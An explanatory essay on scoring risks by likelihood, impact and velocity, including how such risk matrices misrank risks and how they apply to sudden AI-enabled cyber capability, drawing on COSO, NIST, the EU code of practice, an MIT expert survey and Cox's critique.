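# Can risk matrices and velocity scores handle fast-onset AI capability risks?

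## How likelihood, impact and velocity scores work

Companies, universities and government agencies keep lists of risks such as fire, fraud and failed suppliers, and many rank these risks by score. Somebody rates each risk for likelihood and impact, usually from 1 to 5, and a fixed rule turns the two ratings into a priority. Some organisations also rate velocity, meaning how fast the risk takes effect. AI has added the less typical risk that a new model turns out to be able to do something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks, which no earlier model could do reliably.

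Risk specialists disagree about whether likelihood, impact and velocity scores can handle fast-onset AI capability risks. Some would keep the scores. Others distrust the arithmetic and would rather estimate probabilities and losses directly with a quantitative model, or rely on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of model ability at which a developer must have specified safeguards in place. All of them start from the same basic scoring method.

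### From description to priority

The list is called a risk register. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, sets out a template with twelve columns, including a description of the risk, its likelihood and impact, an exposure rating that combines the two, a priority, the planned response and its cost, and an owner who is accountable for the risk. A register records risks as they stand at a single point in time, so its keepers have to revise it.

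Each entry in a risk register begins with a description of the risk. Quinn and colleagues want it to state the cause, what it affects and the consequence for the business, so "I'm worried about floods" is too vague. To paraphrase one of their examples, construction workers sever a fibre-optic cable that has no protective conduit, the data centre loses its connection, and the organisation's financial systems go offline. Suppose a firm enters this risk in its register. Based on local records, its engineers expect about one such cut in 40 years, and they estimate the loss at $2 million.

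The firm needs scales to rate the risk. Curtis and Carey (2012) drew up illustrative ones in *Risk Assessment in Practice*, written for COSO, a US body that produces risk management frameworks. Their likelihood scale has two versions, one for yearly frequency and one for probability over the life of an asset or project.

| Rating | Likelihood, by frequency | Likelihood, by probability | Speed of onset |
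|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Once in 2 years or more often | 90% or more | Very rapid, little or no warning, instantaneous |
| 4 | Once in 2 to once in 25 years | 65% to 90% | Days to a few weeks |
| 3 | Once in 25 to once in 50 years | 35% to 65% | A few months |
| 2 | Once in 50 to once in 100 years | 10% to 35% | Several months |
| 1 | Once in 100 years or less often | Under 10% | A year or more |

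COSO also calls velocity "speed of onset". Curtis and Carey define it as the time between an event and when the company first feels its effects. Their impact scale runs from 1 (incidental) to 5 (extreme) and covers money, reputation, regulators, injuries and staff departures. They leave the dollar limits blank for each organisation to fill in. The worst expected consequence determines the rating, so a risk that meets any one of the criteria for a 5 gets a 5.

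The cable cut scores 3 for likelihood because it is expected once in 40 years. It scores 4 for impact if the firm has set its own limits so that $2 million counts as "major". It scores 5 for speed of onset because the financial systems stop as soon as the cable is cut.

The score here depends on which column is used. A cut that happens once in 40 years on average has about a 22% chance of happening during a ten-year lease, which is a 2 in the probability column. Curtis and Carey therefore ask organisations to specify the period whenever they put numbers on likelihood. Bands also differ between organisations. In UNC Greensboro's *Risk Assessment Criteria and Categories* (2023), a 3 means a chance of roughly 40% to 60%, a somewhat narrower band than COSO's.

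A risk matrix then turns the two ratings into a risk level. It is a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other, usually with a colour for each level. Lancaster University's *Risk Scoring Matrix* (2024) multiplies the two ratings and attaches an action to each range of scores. A score of 1 to 4 is low and needs no action; 5 to 11 is moderate, and staff may act if current resources allow; 12 to 16 is high, and action is recommended before the next review; 17 or more is major and needs immediate action. The cable cut scores 3 × 4 = 12, the lowest score in the high range. UNC Greensboro's colour key runs from blue for very low to red for very high, with orange for high.

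Some organisations set the boundaries between risk levels by hand instead of by multiplying the scores, often to give impact more weight. Curtis and Carey describe a grid in which a moderate impact (3) with a frequent likelihood (5) is a high risk, while an extreme impact (5) with a possible likelihood (3) is a very high risk, even though both products are 15.

The last step is to sort the register. In Curtis and Carey's worked example, a company has identified 60 risks, and its executives and board monitor the twelve that fall in the red area of the grid. Our firm would group the cable cut with its other high risks, give it an owner and choose a response, perhaps a second cable on another route.

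### Ratings and measured quantities

The 3 and the 4 in this example are ordinal, which means they show only order. A likelihood score of 4 is higher than a 2, but it does not mean the event is twice as likely. On COSO's frequency scale, an event that happens once in 10 years rates 4 and one that happens once in 75 years rates 2, but the first is seven and a half times as frequent. Events in the same band get the same score even when their frequencies differ greatly, which analysts call range compression. For example, events that happen once in 3 years and once in 24 years both rate 4, although the first is eight times as frequent.

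Yearly frequencies and dollar amounts are measured quantities, so ordinary arithmetic works on them. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss, which is the average yearly cost of the risk over a long run. For the cable cut it is 1/40 × $2 million, or $50,000 a year. Quinn and colleagues define what they call exposure the same way, as the total loss if the risk occurs multiplied by the probability that it will. The firm can compare the $50,000 with the yearly cost of a second cable, but the 12 from the matrix has no unit and can be compared only with other scores from the same grid.

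NIST distinguishes three kinds of risk analysis. Qualitative analysis assigns descriptors such as low or high, while quantitative analysis assigns actual probabilities and losses. Semi-quantitative analysis uses bins or representative numbers that have no meaning outside their own scale. A five-by-five matrix whose cells show likelihood and impact scores multiplied together is semi-quantitative. Quantitative results can be presented as a curve instead of a single average. Quinn and colleagues show one for an imaginary organisation with about a 38% chance of losing $5 million or more in a year.

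### What velocity measures

Interest in risk velocity is older than the AI debate. Osundahunsi (2012), in *Effective project risk management using the concept of risk velocity*, cites a 2007 Deloitte survey in which 70% of finance executives agreed that velocity was a core consideration and 11% had included it in their risk assessments.

Definitions of velocity differ in what they measure. COSO measures the time from the event to its first felt effect. Georgetown University's *Impact, Likelihood and Velocity* uses a similar measure with three coarse levels (under 3 months, 3 to 9 months, over 9 months) and adds a second measure, the time available to react before serious consequences. *Project Risk Management 2.0*, written by Breithaupt and Eick for the consultancy Protiviti, defines velocity as the speed at which an organisation must respond once the risk has become an actual problem. It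 uses a separate rating, the decision interval, for how soon the risk is likely to materialise.

*A Vector-Based Approach to Dynamic Risk Management* (Antoniadis, 2026) explicitly distinguishes lead time velocity, which concerns the time from the present to the event, from impact time velocity, which concerns the time from the event to its full consequences. The cable cut has a high impact time velocity but no particular lead time velocity, since a digger may hit the cable tomorrow or in 60 years. Below, "velocity" has COSO's meaning unless stated otherwise.

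### The formulas

L is the likelihood rating, I is impact and V is velocity. The basic score is L × I, and three formulas include V.

One formula adds velocity to the product of likelihood and impact: (L × I) + V. Wolters Kluwer's *What is risk velocity and should you track it?* (2021) applies it to a risk that scores 4 for both likelihood and impact, which gives a base score of 16. Its velocity scale assigns 3 for hours to days, 2 for days to weeks and 1 for weeks to months, so the final score is 19, 18 or 17.

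The same article takes a second formula, (L + V) × I, from a blog post by Harry Hall. The formula adds likelihood and velocity with equal weight, then multiplies the sum by impact.

Breithaupt and Eick multiply all three ratings, L × I × V, and then overlay the decision interval on the result. This product has the same form as a much older engineering score. In failure mode and effect analysis, which the US military developed in the 1940s, engineers list the ways each part of a system could fail and rate every failure for severity, occurrence and detection, which is how likely someone is to catch the fault before it reaches the user. IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)* explains that the product of these ratings is the risk priority number, which engineers use to decide where to work first. The business version, L × I × V, uses velocity in place of detection.

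With COSO's five-point scale for every rating, the cable cut (L = 3, I = 4, V = 5) comes out as follows.

| Formula | Calculation | Score | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| L × I | 3 × 4 | 12 | 1 to 25 |
| (L × I) + V | 12 + 5 | 17 | 2 to 30 |
| (L + V) × I | 8 × 4 | 32 | 2 to 50 |
| L × I × V | 3 × 4 × 5 | 60 | 1 to 125 |

The four scores have different ranges, so a 32 under one formula can't be compared directly with a 60 under another. An organisation that changes its formula also has to redraw its bands. Lancaster's limits of 4, 11 and 16, for example, fit a score with a maximum of 25. Scoring one entry doesn't show how much each formula would reorder a whole register.

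Osundahunsi's variant divides the probability-and-impact score by the number of days to impact, so a score of 72 with 30 days left gives an urgency of 2.40, the same as a score of 36 with 15 days left. Temple University's *Steps in the Enterprise Risk Management (ERM) Process* adds preparedness to likelihood, impact and velocity.

### When a model release changes the likelihood

The likelihood of an AI capability risk can jump in a single step, whereas the rate at which diggers hit cables changes slowly enough that past records are a fair guide to next year. Suppose the firm's register also lists the risk that criminals break in through its remote-access software, encrypt its files and halt trading. While only a few experts can find a usable flaw in that software, the firm may reasonably rate the likelihood at 2. If a developer then releases a model that can do the experts' part of the job,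 any gang with access to the model can try, and the sensible rating may be 4 even though nothing inside the firm has changed. The release also raises the likelihood for every other company that runs the software.

Uplift is the gain in success, scale or speed that attackers get from a model. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the European Union's code for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, names cyber offence as one of four risks that its signatories must assess. This risk includes lower barriers to entry for malicious actors. The code's general account of such risks includes "capability-dependent" risks, which grow with model capabilities or may emerge at the frontier of those capabilities, and "high velocity" risks, which "can materialise rapidly, potentially outpacing mitigations".

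"Rapidly" can refer to several different periods of time, as a hypothetical example with made-up durations shows. The firm reviews its register on 1 January. On 1 March, a developer finishes the first model that can reliably break into the remote-access software, and lets only its own staff and a few vetted customers use it. On 1 December, someone else releases an equally capable model for anyone to download. A gang attacks two weeks later and makes the files useless within six hours of breaking in. The firm would need four months to replace the software with something safer.

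| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability arrival | The date on which some model can first do the dangerous task reliably | 1 March, two months after the review |
| Diffusion lag | The time from capability arrival until likely attackers can use an equally capable model | Nine months |
| Time to harm | The time from the start of an attack until its damage is felt | Six hours |
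| Response time | The time a defender needs, once warned, to put an effective safeguard in place | Four months |

COSO's velocity rating depends only on the six hours, so it is 5 in both January and December. If somebody reopens the entry, the likelihood rating rises from 2 to 4. With an impact of 4, that raises the basic score from 8 to 16, or from moderate to high on Lancaster's bands. Antoniadis's lead time runs from the January review to the attack in mid-December, so it combines the wait for the capability, the diffusion lag and the two weeks the gang took to strike into one figure.

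Response time is how long the defender needs to complete its response, and whether that is fast enough depends on when the warning comes. If the firm hears of the new model on 1 March and starts work that day, it finishes on 1 July, five months before the gang can get an equivalent. If the first warning is the attack, the firm has six hours to do four months of work.

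## The case for scoring AI risks this way

A firm that spends ten minutes on each risk can rate all 60 entries on its register in ten hours. It couldn't build 60 quantitative models in that time, and most of the risks wouldn't justify the work. Curtis and Carey make this argument for COSO when they compare methods. They describe rating as relatively quick and easy, but say quantitative analysis can be slow and costly, especially at first.

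The argument is stronger for AI risks, because the loss data often don't exist. The firm with the fibre-optic cable had local records of severed cables, but no one has records of break-ins by gangs using a model that came out last month. The firm's security staff can still judge that such a break-in has gone from unlikely to likely, and score it a 4. They could write "12% a year" instead, but that figure would rest on the same judgement and look better founded than it is. Curtis and Carey list this as a drawback of quantitative methods, and note that some risks can't be quantified meaningfully.

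Scores also let people with different jobs work through the same list. Curtis and Carey prefer workshops to interviews and surveys for this reason. In their example of a security breach, staff from IT, legal, public relations and operations each know something different about the causes and consequences. In the remote-access case, the IT staff may know that a replacement takes four months, while only the operations manager knows how long the firm can survive without trading. None of them needs training in statistics to use a five-point scale with a description at each level.

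A defender can also argue that the firm needn't wait for a yearly review to respond to a sudden jump in AI capability. Curtis and Carey separate fairly static risks, which an organisation can reassess periodically, from dynamic ones that need continual monitoring. The firm could treat the remote-access entry as dynamic and rescore it on the day it hears of an AI model that can break in. Changing a 2 to a 4 takes a minute. Finding out that such a model exists is harder, but it would be just as hard for a firm that used a quantitative risk model.

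### Speed of onset as a second look

In COSO's guidance, Curtis and Carey describe an organisation first ranking its risks by criteria such as impact and likelihood, then reviewing the order in light of other considerations, including speed of onset, or velocity. The guidance doesn't put velocity into a formula, but the risk matrix shows it by the size of each dot.

In their worked example, Curtis and Carey rate the twelve risks that the company reports to its board. The six below have the highest products of impact and likelihood, calculated from those ratings.

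| Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Product | Speed of onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper price rise | 4.3 | 4.7 | 20.2 | 4 |
| Work stoppage | 4.4 | 4.5 | 19.8 | 3 |
| Supply chain disruption | 4.8 | 3.7 | 17.8 | 4 |
| New local competitors | 3.9 | 4.5 | 17.6 | 1 |
| New substitute products | 4.5 | 3.6 | 16.2 | 1 |
| Breach of US foreign bribery law | 4.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 5 |

Substitute products and the bribery breach score almost the same on the first step. But substitutes take a year or more to hurt the company, whereas a bribery case can hit it with no warning, so a reviewer has a good reason to swap their ranks. An L × I × V formula would change the ranking much more. The bribery breach would score 80 and new substitutes 16, which would put the breach almost level with the copper price at the top of the list.

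The second step has a limit that matters for AI. Curtis and Carey's example of the adjustment reorders risks within one level, the "very high" group. In January the remote-access break-in has a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 4, so it would appear as a large dot in a moderate cell, and somebody reviewing only the red area wouldn't see it.

Curtis and Carey also warn that in a qualitative setting "the numbers are labels and not suitable for mathematical manipulation", but they acknowledge that some organisations multiply the ratings anyway to get a preliminary ranking. Their own example doesn't seem to follow the warning either, since an impact of 4.8 presumably comes from averaging several people's ratings, which is also arithmetic.

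The practitioner essay *In defence of risk heat maps* recommends multiplying the scores because risk is commonly defined as chance times impact. It treats the choice between adding and multiplying as unimportant for decisions. This is nearly true on the essay's own three-by-three grid, where the two rules differ only over one tie. On a five-by-five grid, however, they can rank the same two risks in opposite orders. A risk rated 1 and 5 scores higher than a risk rated 2 and 3 if the firm adds the ratings (6 against 5), but lower if it multiplies them (5 against 6).

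After the ranking, the company in COSO's example plots its twelve top risks by impact and vulnerability to see where it is badly prepared. It then marks all twelve for quantification and probabilistic modelling. Scoring takes little effort, so a company can score every risk in its register and use the results to choose which ones to model. A risk matrix can therefore be useful for a first pass even if most of the criticism of risk matrices is right.

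### What the defenders claim

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* also describes using a matrix as a screening tool to help decide which issues need treatment first and which need no further thought for now. Screening requires much less precision than a full ranking does. It doesn't matter whether the firm ranks the cable cut seventh or ninth, as long as it doesn't drop a dangerous risk from further review. The main error to avoid is therefore giving a low score to a risk that deserved a high one.

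In *What's right with risk matrices?*, the risk consultant Julian Talbot (2017) credits matrices with promoting robust discussion, keeping workshops on track and giving some consistency to priorities. He suggests that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. In *What's wrong with risk matrices?*, Talbot (2023) argues that many critics blame the tool when the method is at fault. On this view, looking at a matrix in isolation is as bad as trusting a probability distribution without knowing what went into it.

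*How To Use A Risk Matrix* (Talbot, 2020) opens by conceding that better tools exist, and is aimed at organisations that insist on using a matrix anyway. One of its fixes is for vaguely named risks, and it applies directly to AI. People can't rate a one-word risk such as "terrorism" because each of them will imagine a different event. "AI cyberattack" has the same problem, since it could mean a teenager sending better phishing emails or a government shutting down a power grid.

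These are the opinions of an experienced practitioner, and no trial supports them. The point about discussion could also count against scoring, because if most of the benefit comes from talking, a group might get the same benefit from any well-run agenda.

In *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) found that different assessors could give the same hazard in public leisure activities vastly different ratings. The ratings still varied widely after the assessors had time to reflect and learn, which Ball and Watt attributed to differences in worldview and belief. They concluded that matrices used in this way may be of little or no benefit. This counts against the claim that matrices make ratings more consistent. A defender could reply that a workshop at least reveals such disagreements, though only if the group records them instead of settling on a middle score.

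### How people read a matrix

Most criticism of risk matrices has been mathematical, such as Cox's 2008 paper on how they misrank risks. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) instead tested whether people understand them, in two randomised online experiments with members of the British public.

The first had 1,426 participants. Each person saw two imaginary flood risks in one of four formats: a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grow towards the high end, or a short paragraph of text. The likelihood bands came from the UK's National Risk Register, where each band covers probabilities five times higher than the one below. Participants then answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two had fallen more in likelihood.

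Participants did badly in every format. They averaged 7.6 out of 18 with the standard matrix and 7.2 with the text, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Only the logarithmic matrix produced significantly higher scores than the text, with an average of 7.75.

In the second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, Sutherland and colleagues also varied the labels on the scales. Half the participants saw the usual 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the rest saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. Both groups read that each level was five times the last, but the average score was 7.6 with the usual labels and 10.4 with the new ones. The gain was still large when they removed the questions that people could answer by reading the new labels off the axis.

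The labels seem to matter more than the grid. In one pair of conditions with the new labels, people who read text averaged 10.9 and people who saw the standard matrix averaged 10.3. With the easier questions included, such as reading off the likelihood of risk A, matrices beat text overall in the second experiment. The standard matrix averaged 14.0 out of 24 and text averaged 12.9. This gives some support to the claim that a matrix is easy to understand, but mostly for looking things up. The participants were members of the public, only a minority of whom had used a matrix before, and they looked at only one or two risks at a time. A matrix may help more when there are 60 risks to take in.

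The remote-access entry's rise from 2 to 4 after the new model's release looks like a doubling. On the National Risk Register's bands, it would be a 25-fold rise, from between 0.2% and 1% to between 5% and 25%. The new labels would show it as a rise from 5 to 125.

Coloured cells can also bias people towards moving a risk from one colour to another, according to studies summarised in *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, a leaflet by Sutherland and Protopopescu from a Cambridge research centre. The bias was strongest in highly numerate people, who are also the most likely to use a matrix at work. Sutherland and Protopopescu advise avoiding colour when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them.

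Suppose the firm can afford to lower either the likelihood of the remote-access break-in from 4 to 3 or that of the cable cut from 3 to 2. Both have an impact of 4, so either option lowers a score by four points. The break-in goes from 16 to 12 and stays in Lancaster's high range, while the cable cut goes from 12 to 8 and drops to moderate. With likelihood bands that grow fivefold, lowering the likelihood of the break-in removes about five times as much probability, even though the change of colour makes the cable cut look like the better choice.

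### Scores in the EU's code

European rules also allow risk scores. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act, according to a statement on the website *AI Act Documents* by the chairs who led the drafting. Under Measure 3.4 of the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), developers estimate the probability and severity of systemic risks, the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. They may express the result as a risk score, a risk matrix or a probability distribution. Describing a cyber risk as unlikely but high in impact is therefore an acceptable format.

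This allows developers to use the format, but they still have to justify what they put in the cells. Signatories will often need methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. That exception resembles COSO's first screen but has a stricter test for setting a risk aside. The code also calls for risk tiers and timeline estimates, which belong to a different approach, capability thresholds.

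The EU code lists "high velocity" as a characteristic in Appendix 1.2.2, which developers consult while deciding which risks to assess. Under Measure 3.4, they then estimate probability and severity, with no separate term for speed. COSO instead considers speed after the first ranking of risks. Neither multiplies velocity into a score, so neither is a precedent for the L × I × V formula.

### A more careful two-axis chart

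The most ambitious attempt to rate AI risks by likelihood and severity is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), an MIT-led survey of 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. It covered 24 kinds of risk, but each expert rated severity only for the kinds they knew about.

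Saeri and colleagues asked each expert to divide 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The levels run from negligible to catastrophic, with descriptions for ten areas of harm. The top three levels look like this for deaths and money.

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
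| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more |

An expert may think that AI-enabled attacks will probably do moderate damage but might do enormous damage. With this method they can record both beliefs, whereas on a risk matrix they would have to choose one cell.

The experts answered twice, once for a future in which organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards, and once for a future in which they add pragmatic, cost-effective ones. Without new safeguards, the experts gave "weapons and cyberattacks" a 21.0% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, with a 95% confidence interval of 15.1% to 27.5%. With them, the estimate fell to 12%. Experts also chose this category most often as one of their top three concerns (26.8%).

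These answers can still be plotted on a chart that resembles a risk matrix. MIT's *Severity × Likelihood Scatterplot* places each risk by its expected severity and its likelihood of significant harm, and a line connects the risk's position without new safeguards to its position with them. Readers get the overview that defenders of matrices value, and can look up the full distribution behind each point.

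An average severity score can hide the worst outcomes, so the distribution is worth checking too. The weapons and cyberattacks category had a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, as did "dangerous capabilities" and "competitive dynamics". The chance of catastrophe was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics, but the intervals overlap, so the order of the three categories is uncertain. A risk with even odds of levels 3 and 4 has a mean of 3.5. So does a risk with a 20% chance of level 5, 30% each for levels 4 and 3, and 20% for level 2. The mean also treats the five levels as evenly spaced, which is the arithmetic on labels that Curtis and Carey warned about.

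Putting the cyber result back into a standard matrix would lose even more information. A 21% chance over five years rates 2 in COSO's probability column, so with an impact of 5 it scores 10, which is moderate on Lancaster's bands. The same chance equals about once in 21 years, which rates 4 in COSO's frequency column and scores 20, or major. The survey avoids this problem by reporting both the percentage and the period.

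The 21% forecast covers biological, chemical, nuclear and autonomous weapons as well as cyberattacks, and offensive cyber capability appears again under "dangerous capabilities". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts specialise in AI risk and have no record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. They also didn't ask the experts how quickly each harm would strike. They chose a five-year period partly to include plausible jumps in capability, so an expert who expected a sudden jump could count it in the percentage but couldn't record whether it would come in 2026 or 2030.

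## The case against: how risk matrices misrank risks

Screening with a risk matrix is only safe if dangerous risks don't get low ratings. Critics argue that even careful raters can't guarantee this, because the grid itself causes some of the errors. Much of their case builds on *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), which examines when a matrix's ratings agree with a calculation of the risk. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

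A two-by-two matrix shows why the share is so small. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, with the dividing line at 0.5. The cell where both are high is red, the cell where both are low is green, and the other two are yellow. Every red risk has an expected loss above 0.25 and every green risk has one below it, so a red risk is always larger than a green one. But yellow risks have expected losses from almost 0 to 0.5, so colour alone can't show whether a yellow risk is larger or smaller than a red, green or other yellow one. With risks spread evenly over the grid, only one pair in eight consists of a red and a green.

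### Cox's three conditions

Cox then worked out which colourings are consistent with expected loss. Eight to Late's 2009 blog post, *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, goes through the argument. A likelihood of 0.2 and a severity of 0.5 give an expected loss of 0.1, as do 0.25 and 0.4, or 0.5 and 0.2. All points with an expected loss of 0.1 form a curve that slopes down across the grid. Cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so they can't follow the curve.

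Cox's minimum condition is weak consistency, which means that every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell. This means a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. If it did, the equal-risk curve through the middle of that edge would have some green points above it and some red points below it. A red cell also can't be in the bottom row or the left-hand column, because every cell there contains risks close to zero, some of which are smaller than risks in the green corner cell. A weakly consistent matrix therefore needs at least three colours.

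Betweenness means that a small increase in both likelihood and severity shouldn't move a risk straight from green to red. Any upward-sloping line from a green cell to a red one must pass through an intermediate colour. No two-by-two matrix can meet this condition, because a diagonal line through the centre goes directly from the lowest cell to the highest.

Ideally, risks with equal expected losses would have the same colour, but the sloping curves that connect such risks make that impossible. Cox's third condition, consistent colouring, requires matching colours only at the extremes, red and green. A cell is red if it contains risks as large as those in other red cells and none as small as those in a green cell. A cell is green if it contains risks as small as those in other green cells and none as large as those in a red cell.

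Under the three conditions together, every cell in the left-hand column and the bottom row must be green, and no cell in the next column or row can be red. Only one four-by-four matrix with equal bands and three colours meets all three conditions.

| Likelihood | Severity 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
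| 0.25 to 0.5 | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| 0 to 0.25 | Green | Green | Green | Green |

Only one pattern is permitted for a three-by-three matrix, with a single red cell in the top right corner. Two are permitted for a five-by-five matrix, and Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, shows one with 17 green cells and three red ones. Lancaster's multiplication rule, by contrast, puts only eight cells in the lowest level.

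Even a matrix that meets all three conditions can misrank risks, because the conditions guarantee only that red risks are ranked correctly against green ones. On the grid above, a risk with a likelihood of 0.95 and a severity of 0.24 is green and has an expected loss of about 0.23. A risk that scores 0.3 on both axes is yellow, but its expected loss is only 0.09.

### Worse than a coin toss

Cox's best-known example uses the two-by-two matrix again, with "low", "medium" and "high" in place of the colours. This time the risks lie on the line frequency = 0.75 − severity, so more severe risks happen less often. The table shows a few points on the line.

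| Severity | Frequency | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | Medium | 0.035 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | Medium | 0.110 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | Low | 0.125 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | Low | 0.125 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |

Every medium risk has an expected loss of at most 0.125, and every low risk has an expected loss of at least 0.125. Someone who always ranked a medium risk above a low one would be wrong every time, while a coin toss would be right about half the time. Cox therefore calls matrices "worse than useless" for risks like these.

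The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal, so the risks in the middle of the line have the largest expected losses. They rate low because neither of their numbers exceeds 0.5. The risks at either end rate medium because one of their numbers is high, even though the other is so small that their expected losses are small.

A negative correlation between frequency and severity doesn't always cause this error. If frequency = 1.25 − severity, the balanced risks fall in the high cell instead, and the matrix correctly ranks them above the medium ones. The error depends on the line's position as well as its slope, and someone who has only the ratings can't tell where the line is.

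Likelihood and severity are often negatively correlated in practice. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) points out that organisations have spent years making their most serious hazards rarer. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* (Rozell, 2015) observes that the least likely terrorist attacks tend to do the most damage. A catastrophic cyberattack made possible by a new AI model would also fit this pattern, at least while its likelihood is still rated low.

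The matrix in Cox's example overrates rare, severe risks because severity has a maximum of 1, so the worst possible loss is only twice as large as one on the border between low and high. Financial losses have no such maximum, so a matrix can underrate rare, severe financial risks.

### Rare catastrophes and range compression

Suppose a firm using COSO's impact scale gives a 4 to losses of $10 million to $100 million and a 5 to anything larger. It rates likelihood using COSO's frequency bands and multiplies the two ratings. One risk would cost $11 million and is expected once in 20 years (0.05 a year). Another would cost $50 billion and is expected once in 125 years (0.008 a year).

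| | $11 million loss | $50 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood rating | 4 | 1 |
| Impact rating | 4 | 5 |
| Score | 16 | 5 |
| Level on Lancaster's bands | High | Moderate |
| Expected loss per year | $0.55 million | $400 million |

The catastrophe has over 700 times the expected loss but less than a third of the score. It happens about one-sixth as often, which lowers its likelihood score by three points, and it is about 4,500 times larger, which raises its impact score by only one point. Screening limited to high and major risks would exclude it.

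Range compression also hides differences between risks in the same cell. The cell for a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 4 contains expected losses from $0.4 million to $50 million a year, a 125-fold range. Curtis and Carey acknowledge in their COSO guidance that risks at the same level can differ substantially in size, which they list as a disadvantage of qualitative methods.

The top impact band has no upper limit, and Rozell warns that such catch-all categories hide outliers. Adding a limit higher up helps only until someone thinks of a larger loss. Cox's conditions don't solve this. The bottom right cell of our firm's matrix contains every loss above $100 million that happens less than once in 100 years. Some of these risks have expected losses close to zero, so the cell can't be red. Others have larger expected losses than some red risks, so it can't be green. The cell must therefore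 be yellow, and a risk that costs the firm an average of $400,000 a year gets the same rating as one that costs $400 million a year.

The top frequency band can hide large differences too. Krisper retells an example of Cox's in which one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both are "frequent", and the ten-pound leak gets the higher rating because each spill is worse, even though the small leak loses 52.5 pounds a week. On COSO's scale, an attack that succeeds every day and one that succeeds every other year both rate 5 for likelihood, so a firm would miss most of the change if AI made small attacks much more common.

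A defender of risk matrices could object that expected loss is the wrong measure. Wall (2011) argues in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* that a risk also depends on how strongly the decision maker wants to avoid each outcome, which likelihood and impact don't capture. Wall uses a behavioural economics model in which people's dislike of a loss grows more slowly than the loss itself. The model raises the loss to a power, which most studies put between 0.5 and 0.8.

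This doesn't justify the scores in the example. Even with a power of 0.5, which shrinks the difference between the two losses the most, the $50 billion loss counts about 67 times as much as the $11 million one. After allowing for its lower frequency, it is still about 11 times as bad. A firm that would be bankrupted by the larger loss may well want to weight it more heavily than its expected loss.

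### Thirty papers from the oil industry

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014), in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, looked for these faults in published matrices. They searched OnePetro, a database of oil and gas papers, and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices. They removed 120 from before 2000. From the remaining 407, they selected the 68 that recommended matrices as best practice and also showed one. Some papers used the same example, so the final sample was 30.

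All 30 broke at least one of Cox's rules. They also used yellow for medium risks, although in Cox's scheme yellow mainly keeps red and green apart. In eight papers, the matrix was structured so that a rare outcome could be rated yellow despite having a larger expected loss than the outcomes in red cells.

Thomas and colleagues tested the arithmetic on an example adapted from a 2010 article in *World Oil*, in which a drilling crew loses fluid in a section of a well. The example has three possible outcomes and uses a six-point scale. Most of the 30 papers give the worst outcomes the highest number, but five reverse the scale, so that 1 is the worst and the lowest product has the highest priority. The expected losses below use the mid-range figures that Thomas and colleagues chose for each loss.

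| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $3m | $1.2m | 5 × 4 = 20 (first) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $12.5m | $1.25m | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (third) |
| Blowout | 5% | $50m | $2.5m | 2 × 6 = 12 (third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (first) |

Reversing the scale moves the blowout from last place to first, although nothing about the well has changed. The usual scale also ranks the three outcomes in the opposite order of their expected losses.

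The reversal happens because balanced ratings have a larger product than lopsided ratings with the same sum. The ratings for the well-control problem and the blowout both add up to 8, but 3 × 5 is more than 2 × 6. When the scale counts down, the ratings become 4 × 2 and 5 × 1, so the blowout has the smaller product, which now means a higher priority. Adding the ratings avoids this, because reversing both scales then replaces each total with 14 minus that total, which keeps the priority order the same.

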